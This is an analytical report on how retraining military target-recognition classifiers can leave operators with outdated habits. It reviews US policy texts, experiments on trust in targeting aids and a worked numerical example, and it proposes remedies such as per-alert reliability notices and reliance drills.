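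Investigators have little reason to study changes that went well. *Machine Failing* is unusual in examining software upgrades during the 2021 Kabul airlift as well as accidents, but one example can't show how often such changes go well. China Airlines normally promoted first officers on larger aircraft, such as the 747, to captain on smaller ones, such as the A300. Other pilots presumably made the same move as the Nagoya captain and landed safely for years, but nobody can tell whether former 747 pilots were more likely than other A300 pilots to fight the autopilot without knowing how many there were.

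## How military classifiers are updated and what operators are told

The crews in the Patriot shootings misjudged a system that had apparently stayed the same. Some newer weapons and targeting systems contain a classifier that developers can retrain during a war, so operators may face different errors with each new version.

### Why armed forces retrain target-recognition models

A target-recognition model learns from labelled images and works best on similar ones. A model trained on pictures of tanks in summer fields may miss the same tanks in snow, or when a new drone films them with a cheaper camera or from a steeper angle. Developers can add pictures from the new terrain or sensor and retrain it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of drone types that Ukraine uses at around 400, and these presumably carry many different cameras.

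The enemy also changes the model's inputs. Soldiers who suspect the other side of using software to find their tanks can cover them with netting or put out wooden decoys. If developers retrain the model to reject the decoys, it may also start to miss some real tanks that the old version detected, such as those under tarpaulins.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) lists decoys and other countermeasures among the possible causes of weapon failure. It requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Most autonomous weapons also cannot enter service until it has been shown that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

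### How often new versions arrive

CSIS reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a program of record (an established programme). It also describes automatic target recognition as routine on Ukrainian drones. Pilots still fly most of the drones, according to Hunder (2026) in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. Hunder quotes Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, who expects the side that has more data and understands it better to gain the advantage.

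That gives both armies a reason to keep retraining on new footage. But neither CSIS nor Hunder says how often developers retrain Maven's models or those on Ukrainian drones. Frequent retraining is therefore an assumption, though a plausible one in a war where the two sides launch thousands of drones a day.

Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, mentions proposals to ban online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting itself after deployment. Under such a ban, a model would change only when someone installed a new version, so there would be a definite time to tell operators about the change, which there would not be if the model learned continuously.

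### The 30-day target for commercial models

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, aims to deploy vendors' latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange this with vendors. The department must also treat it as a primary criterion when buying models in future.

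The 30-day target covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It doesn't set a timetable for the classifier in a drone or missile, which usually has no public release to count from. It also limits only the delay after a release, not the time between updates. A unit using models from three vendors, each releasing a new one every four months, would receive nine new models a year.

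People who choose targets may still end up using frontier models. One of the memorandum's projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. If these agents run on commercial models, a vendor's new release could change the advice that targeting staff receive. Hegseth also wants developers of AI capabilities in general to collect feedback within days and push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

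There is a serious case for speed, because if the enemy has learned to fool the current version, every week of testing or training is another week in which operators have a classifier that fails. However, Hegseth also wants to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and he writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". A monthly board will have authority to waive non-statutory requirements. The memorandum contains nothing about telling users how a new model differs from the old one.

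### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still use a classifier to find possible targets and point them out to the operator.

The Department of Defense requires interfaces that report the system's status and that trained operators can readily understand. One way to make an interface clear is to show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. The armed services must train operators in the system's capabilities and certify that they have done so. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to defeat it.

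The directive doesn't define "periodically". If a service reviewed its training once a year and developers retrained the classifier every month, operators could use a dozen versions between reviews.

After a weapon's first round of operational tests, the testing rules require the military services to test further changes to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must identify any new operating states and "other relevant changes", and the Pentagon's testing office can order extra tests of each new or revised state.

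These rules cover new modes more clearly than retrained classifiers. A new mode would normally count as a new operating state, so testers would have to identify it. But a retrained classifier can have the same modes, buttons and safety features as before and still make different errors. Testers could report the new errors under "other relevant changes", but the directive doesn't define that phrase, and nobody has to pass the findings on to operators.

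Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval. A munition approved for attacking tanks in the desert would presumably need a new review if developers retrained it to attack boats. It probably wouldn't need one if they retrained it on more pictures of the same tanks in the same desert, even though this might change which vehicles it mistakes for tanks.

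Many operators use weapons that are exempt from this senior review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, including those in which a classifier raises an alert and a person selects the target, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, a description that seems to fit the Patriot. The rules on testing and training still apply to all of these weapons, and modifications to them still require a legal review. For weapons that need the senior review, the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

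It is less clear how the directive applies to targeting software on a headquarters computer. The directive excludes anything that is not a weapon system, but it covers weapons that point out or prioritise possible targets. CSIS argues that people still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition, and that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs the attack. If officials treat a program like Maven as separate from the weapon, the people who rely on it may lack the guarantees of testing and training that the weapon's operators have.

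Outsiders can't easily check how the review treats updates. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year. In the week of the 3 September deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* was still discussing what the revision should achieve. No public report of a revised directive had turned up by 2 December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or completed the revision without publicity, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

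NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This should prevent a vendor from changing a model as quietly as OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025. But a procurement official could approve an update without the operators hearing of it.

The same order calls for a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations for people in national security work. Such a course could teach operators that retraining may change which inputs a classifier gets wrong, but they would need to be told separately which ones had changed in their own system.

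According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its June draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the existing review process into law. The board that Hegseth created can waive only requirements that are not in a statute, so it could not waive the review process if the draft became law.

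The draft would also require weapons to give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data and to keep records of how they selected targets. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could include cases missing from accident files because operators noticed a change in time. An office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds would be responsible for the testing.

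### The responsible-AI toolkit

The Defense Department's responsible-AI toolkit gives more practical advice on updates. Its checklist for systems already in use, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, tells teams to set up procedures for rolling out updates and to consider whether an update will involve risky downtime. Teams should retrain models often enough to keep them relevant, at intervals they choose, and check that new data doesn't make the system worse. They should also monitor users for errors, misuse and loss of skill.

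If a system behaves in unintended ways, teams should be able to switch it off or return to an earlier version. Going back is a second change for operators who have begun to adjust to the new version, so it may need its own notice.

Under the checklist, teams should keep users' training up to date, but no item covers telling users what an update changed. Before a system is retired, however, teams should give users a clear timetable and explain what to expect. An operator could therefore get more information about a system's retirement than about a new version she has to use the next day.

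The toolkit may have changed since January 2026, because Hegseth's memorandum ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to align existing AI guidance with it.

### Proposals for repeated assessment

In a paper published by the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik argues that reviewing a system before use isn't enough. He imagines a month-long operation in which autonomous drones kill civilians because the software misreads a traditional clothing pattern from one angle. In his scenario, testers had tried typical regional clothing but not from that angle, and several platoons in the region report similar incidents.

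On Kwik's account, the first deaths could be a genuine accident, since nobody had reason to expect the error. The later ones are harder to excuse, because the armed forces could have reported and analysed the first incident and warned the other platoons. He proposes two mechanisms for continually incorporating lessons learned after deployment, one for weapons reviews and one for systems in use. He presents them as best practice, not a binding legal obligation, although he argues that the spirit of the laws of war requires all feasible steps to prevent a known failure from repeating.

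Such a process could spread one unit's discovery to the others. But a warning about the clothing pattern would describe only one version of the software. After developers retrained the model, someone would have to withdraw or rewrite the warning, or operators would keep guarding against an error that no longer occurred.

Kwik also cites explainability requirements in the United States and NATO, which are meant to make opaque systems easier to understand. Hatherley objects that ordinary explanation tools in medicine describe only the current version of a system, and that objection would apply here too.

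In *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) write that commanders and operators need training and experience in how to trust the inputs, process and outputs of "any particular AI model". If so, some of that experience no longer applies when developers replace the model. The study draws on published research and interviews with experts and users, so it offers informed opinion and does not measure how operators respond to an update.

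Balis and O'Neill think trust in the wider organisation is the hardest part of the problem, and perhaps the most important. They doubt that closer human control of the technology will prevent misuse, and recommend more experimentation in training and exercises. CSIS recommends using new software in exercises from the start and analysing its performance after each mission, so that the armed forces know where it fails. Exercises with each major new version would give operators a chance to see its errors before they had to rely on it.

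### Notice and requalification

None of the four US policy texts in the table expressly requires anyone to tell operators what an update changed or to check that they can still use the system properly (requalification).

| Text | Who must learn of a change | What it requires on training |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense) | Testers, and senior officials if a variant needs a new review | Certification of operators and periodic review of training |
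| Checklist for systems in use (Tradewind AI) | Users, when a system is retired; not stated for updates | Training that stays relevant |
| January 2026 memorandum (Department of War) | Not stated | Not stated |
| NSPM-11 (White House) | The government, if a vendor makes a material change | A general AI curriculum |

A lawyer could argue that Directive 3000.09 implies both duties. It requires commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, certification and operator training. If an update changes what the weapon can do, a cautious commander might conclude that the operators' old certification no longer covers it. But the directive doesn't specify when a certification lapses, and a commander who hasn't heard about the change has no reason to ask whether it has. The armed services may have stricter rules for individual weapons.

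Civil aviation's differences training sets out more explicitly what pilots must learn about a new aircraft variant. To grade a retrained classifier in the same way, a regulator would need to know which cases it now gets wrong that it previously got right, and the reverse. Comparing the old and new versions case by case would reveal many of these changes, but the directive requires only testing after a modification.

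## What the evidence predicts for weapon operators

No published experiment appears to have tested trained military operators who learned one version of a target classifier and then worked with another. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest published studies varied the reliability of a targeting aid or compared future officers with civilians. Any prediction about how weapon updates will affect operators is therefore an inference, mostly from studies of students, drivers, doctors and people playing games.

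### The nearest military tests

*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 12 expert image analysts from the Israeli Air Force searched radar images for targets. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, and a simulated aid drew red rectangles around some of them. The share of marked objects that were real targets was 80% in one block of 12 images, 50% in another and 33% in the third. The researchers told the analysts this figure before each block. The analysts also searched mirror images of the same scenes without the aid.

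With the 80% aid, the analysts found 71% of the targets, 13 percentage points more than without it, but the share of other objects they wrongly marked also rose by 10 points. With the 33% aid, the share of targets they found fell by 13 points and the share of other objects they wrongly marked fell by 5. The 50% aid made almost no difference. The aids changed how willing the analysts were to call something a target. There was no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other objects, though an experiment with only 12 analysts could have missed a modest one.

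Trained analysts can evidently adjust within a few images when told how reliable an aid is. But they had no time to get used to one aid before switching to the next, and they received only a single reliability figure for each. A retrained classifier could make errors on different objects while its overall reliability stayed the same, and a single figure would not show that change.

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022), 22 US Army drone operators flew a simulated one-hour mission. Half had a target-identification aid that was 90% accurate, and half had one that was 70% accurate. Scores on two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. On two individual questions, operators with the more accurate aid rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over their own judgment when unsure. Selecting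 individual questions makes a chance finding more likely, and each group had only 11 operators.

Each operator used only one aid, so none had to revise their mental model of it. The result still gives some reason to doubt that operators would quickly notice a small decline in an aid's accuracy, since one aid was wrong three times as often as the other and questionnaire answers barely differed between the two groups.

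*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

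The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about what we would expect if 236 people each saw five images, received AI advice on 44% of them, and had no trials removed. The figure is therefore poor evidence that cadets distrust AI.

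Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The researchers had decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, though they interpret the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets had good reason to believe the description, and so would an operator who reads that an updated version has passed its tests.

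### A worked example with two versions

Suppose a classifier sends an operator 200 alerts, 100 about vehicles in open ground and 100 about vehicles in towns. Version 1 is correct on 98% of the open-ground alerts and 85% of the town alerts. The operator has learned this from experience, so she accepts open-ground alerts unchecked and checks every town alert. Her checks catch 80% of the errors in town alerts. The developers then retrain the classifier, and nobody tells her what has changed. Version 2 is correct on 92% of open-ground alerts and 97% of town alerts.

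All these numbers are invented. An error here is an alert about something that isn't a target, so each error the operator doesn't catch could lead to an attack on the wrong vehicle.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors in open ground | 2 | 8 |
| Classifier's errors in towns | 15 | 3 |
| Classifier's errors in total | 17 | 11 |
| Errors that get through if she checks town alerts | 5 | 8.6 |
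| Errors that get through if she checks open-ground alerts | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| Errors that get through if she checks a random half | 10.2 | 6.6 |

The updated classifier makes about a third fewer errors, but the number that get past the operator rises from 5 to 8.6. If she had reversed her rule on the day of the update, that number would have fallen to 4.6. A newcomer with no knowledge of the classifier who checked alerts at random would let 6.6 through for the same amount of work. The operator now does worse with her experience than she would without it, which is negative transfer in the strict sense.

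Switching to version 2 while keeping the old rule hurts careful operators the most. If the operator had caught every error in towns, the number of errors that get through would rise from 2 to 8. If she had caught fewer than half of them, fewer errors would get through with version 2, because she had been missing so many in towns.

She would also be slow to discover the problem. An ideal observer needs about 57 verified outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 that accuracy has fallen from 98% to 92%, by the likelihood-ratio method used earlier for 90% and 80%. If someone verifies one open-ground alert in ten, that takes about 570 open-ground alerts, of which about 46 would be errors, compared with 11 under version 1. At 200 alerts a day, it would take nearly six days, and another version might arrive before then.

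The improvement in towns would be much easier to see, because she checks every alert there. The share of town alerts she finds wrong would fall from 12% to 2.4%, and she would need only about 48 alerts to reach the same odds. She would learn within a day that the new version is better in towns, but might not learn for a week that it is worse in open ground. If she concluded that it was better everywhere and stopped checking town alerts as well, all 11 errors would get through, more than twice as many as before the update.

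The example leaves out real targets that the classifier misses or the operator wrongly rejects. It also assumes that both versions raise the same number of alerts and that she checks equally well in both settings. Other numbers could easily make the update beneficial. To predict the effect on an operator, developers need to know where the errors have moved and which alerts she checks.

### What operators are likely to get wrong

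The best-supported prediction is that operators will miss a shift in a classifier's errors when nobody describes it to them and few outcomes are verified. Even an ideal observer would need many outcomes to detect a small change in a reliable system, and people searching Civil War portraits could not tell when someone had switched the model. The Marvin game showed that a shift in errors can lower people's scores.

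Verification could be worse in war than in either experiment. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano warn that armed forces may judge the effects of an attack through the same data systems that informed the decision to attack. Suppose a classifier mistakes a farm lorry for a missile launcher, then labels the wreck as a destroyed launcher. The records would show the error as a success. An operator who relied on those records could see thousands of outcomes without learning when the classifier is wrong.

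Old habits are likely to return under time pressure, because the old response is ready before the new one. The experiments on fast key presses strongly support this, but the effect was largest when people had well under a second to respond. The effect should therefore be much stronger for an operator who clears a queue of alerts with single clicks than for one who studies each image for ten seconds, as the cadets could.

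Even with more time, an operator who knows that version 2 is different may still look hardest for the errors that version 1 made, just as the chess players' eyes kept returning to the familiar solution. This prediction has only moderate support because, although the chess experiments are sound, chess is very different from sorting alerts.

There is less evidence that operators will assume a new version is better in every respect. The cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, and in the loan and mushroom experiments people who noticed bigger changes in a model's explanations tended to think its accuracy had improved more. Neither study tested whether people check a system less after being told that an update improved it. A new version is often better on average, as in the worked example, but operators would be wrong to assume it is better for every kind of alert.

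The effect on experts is the hardest to predict. Hatherley argues that update opacity is most serious for users who were already familiar with the old version and confident in it. The operator in the worked example fits that description, but an expert operator usually knows both what a tank looks like in a radar image and when the classifier tends to be wrong. An update can make her knowledge of the classifier false, but she still knows what a tank looks like. The Israeli analysts remained about as good at telling targets from other objects whichever aid they had.

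Experts who can check an alert by eye should therefore cope better than novices once they know which alerts to check. People whose skill consists mainly of knowing one version's quirks are most at risk. The laboratory evidence on expertise is mixed, and none of it comes from weapon operators, so these predictions are closer to reasonable guesses than findings.

### Objections to carrying the evidence over

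Soldiers train far more than the volunteers in most of these experiments, which might protect them. The cadets' results support this idea, but the comparison with civilians has weaknesses. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and the civilians took part three years earlier. The groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the researchers couldn't show that military training had caused the difference.

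PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that experienced pilots can tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, so one bad drone doesn't have to lower their trust in the whole swarm. This suggests that trained people can judge parts of a system separately, as the operator would need to do for towns and open ground. But unlike a pilot, who can compare the drones in a swarm with one another, the operator has to compare today's version of the system with her memory of last week's.

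Training probably makes operators less likely to accept bad advice, but it doesn't teach them where a new version fails. Training that thoroughly covered the old version's errors could even make matters worse.

Operators who expect frequent changes may also adapt faster. People learn faster in volatile conditions, and a vague warning helped people estimate the share of coloured rings. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues want Australian units to train with systems that change between missions. This training should teach operators to expect changes.

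But expecting change helps most when people can see the results of their choices. If a new version arrives every three days and the evidence takes six days to collect, the operator knows only that her old rule may be wrong. Her best response might be to spread her checks evenly until she learns more. In the worked example, spreading them evenly would let through 6.6 errors instead of 8.6 after the update, but 10.2 instead of 5 before it, so she should do this only when she has reason to think the error pattern has changed.

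Frequent updates may also make operators distrust the classifier. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports that soldiers in live-fire exercises did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology, despite substantial training. Their trust in one another and in the automated vehicles was low to moderate. Yang and colleagues found that failures change trust more than successes do, so a series of versions that each fail in a new way could gradually reduce trust.

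How long such distrust lasts is uncertain. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people revised their judgement on 10.7% of tasks that followed what they saw as an obvious AI mistake, compared with 22.0% of other tasks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, this gap shrank to less than one percentage point, which could be chance.

Distrust would not necessarily make an operator safer. The Israeli analysts found 52% of the targets when told that only a third of an aid's marks were correct, compared with 66% when they had no aid. An operator who responded to updates this way would attack fewer vehicles by mistake but miss more real threats. She could also distrust the classifier in towns, where it has improved, while still trusting it too much in open ground. Distrust would therefore change which errors to expect without removing the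 problem of outdated knowledge.

The most serious objection is that a classifier that isn't updated may be more dangerous than an updated one whose operator has outdated habits. West and colleagues describe how Russian forces used new camouflage and decoys in 2022 to confuse the object recognition on Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer programmers retrained the model on new pictures and restored its performance within days. In an American exercise, Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes, neither of which was in its training data.

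The same article proposes a system for delivering tested updates within 24 to 72 hours, or even daily. The worked example supports fast updates if the enemy has found a weakness. Suppose decoys cut version 1's accuracy in open ground from 98% to 80%. Using her usual rule, the operator would let 23 errors through with version 1 and 8.6 with version 2, so even an update she misunderstands would be much better than no update.

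Keeping an old version of the software doesn't keep the operator's knowledge accurate. When the enemy changes its camouflage, the classifier's error pattern changes even though its software is the same, and operators get no notice from a developer. Commanders should therefore not delay an urgent update just because operators know the old version, but they have reason to delay a minor one until someone can explain what it changes.

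West and colleagues warn that units that modify their own systems could end up with different configurations. An operator who moved between two such units would face a different system even without a new update, much as the sailors from the USS Antietam did on the USS John S. McCain.

These predictions concern people who review a classifier's alerts, so they should not be extended to all military AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military system do not always apply to another. Some weapons attack without an operator reviewing alerts, although the person who decides where to launch them may still have outdated expectations. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) adds that people can in principle verify whether a classifier identified a vehicle correctly, but may never learn whether an AI-generated plan was the best one available.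 Outdated trust in a planning system could therefore last longer than outdated trust in a classifier.

### Informed human control

Armed forces often reassure critics that a person approves each target. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that such approval may not ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were concerned that AI leaves people less time to intervene. Outdated knowledge is a separate problem because it could lead even an operator with plenty of time to focus on the wrong alerts.

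The update doesn't change the authority of the operator in the worked example. She can still reject any of the 200 alerts, and an official who inspected the procedure would find a trained person making each decision. But she accepts open-ground alerts unchecked because of a belief that was accurate before the update and is now false. She still controls the weapon but is no longer well informed about it.

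Informed control can't require an operator to predict every error, since soldiers use many weapons without knowing exactly how they fail. A more reasonable standard is that she knows which version of the system she is using, knows roughly which kinds of alert need checking, and has time to check them. She can then make useful decisions even if she doesn't know how the classifier works.

High reliability makes the standard harder to maintain. Pfaff cites an argument by Zerilli and others that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. In the worked example, version 1 was so good at open-ground alerts that the operator doesn't check them, which is why new errors there are so harmful.

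The outdated belief may be the unit's rather than the operator's, if the unit wrote the rule about which alerts to check. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with an individual's bias. Retraining the operator would then achieve little until someone rewrote the rule.

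A claim that a human exercises informed control should refer to a particular version of the system and way of working. Evidence that operators controlled version 1 well does not establish that they control version 2 equally well, even if version 2 is more accurate.

### Remedies

The evidence best supports telling operators how reliability has changed for each kind of alert. Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid assessments of a system's reliability, and the analysts in their study adjusted when they received one. In the worked example, a notice that accuracy had fallen to 92% on open ground and risen to 97% in towns could cut the errors that get through from 8.6 to 4.6.

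Developers can detect this decline much more easily than operators can. They can run both versions on a few hundred labelled pictures of open ground and see the decline in minutes, while an operator would need 570 alerts. But the comparison depends on the quality of the pictures, and developers have to sort them by features an operator can recognise, such as terrain. If the new errors have no visible pattern, developers can give operators only an overall figure.

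A notice that a version is new and well tested is much less useful. Whitty (2022), a US Marine officer, writes in *The Battle with Data* that people who work with an AI system would want to know that its model is current and rigorously tested. He also recommends comparing its performance with past results and tracking it as the armed forces track a technician's qualifications. The comparison would help operators if it covered each kind of alert. Being told only that the system was tested could encourage them to check less, as the cadets' response to a similar description suggests.

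Even a good notice won't prevent slips, since students who knew that keys had been swapped still pressed the old ones. The evidence on habits and the logic of differences training suggest that operators who have to act quickly also need timed practice with the new version. A short quiz could then check whether they have understood the change. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes one for a simulated surveillance task, in which people predicted, for example, whether a software agent would go for a distant cluster of targets or a single nearby target. In an equivalent quiz for a classifier, operators would judge which of several alerts is most likely to be wrong.

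The evidence also implies that the operator and the classifier should be tested together. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that testers should involve human users throughout a system's life. Version 2 would pass a test of the classifier alone, because errors would fall from 17 to 11, but a test with experienced operators would show more errors getting through.

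*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately giving operators faulty AI output to see whether they notice. In its hypothetical military example, operators should catch the mistakes by comparing the AI's conclusions with other data, and commanders could introduce a checklist if many operators miss the same ones. Such a drill could reveal within an hour that an operator accepts every open-ground alert. But the planted mistakes would have to resemble those the current classifier makes, or the drill would train operators to look for errors it no longer makes. The proposal is sensible but has not been tested in a military trial.

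Bansal and colleagues suggest preventing the problem by retraining models so that they stay compatible with what users expect. This approach and showing users where two versions differ have both been promising in civilian experiments, but a compatible update isn't always possible. If the enemy has learned to imitate the vehicles that version 1 recognised best, the developers have to change how the classifier treats the alerts that the operator trusts most.
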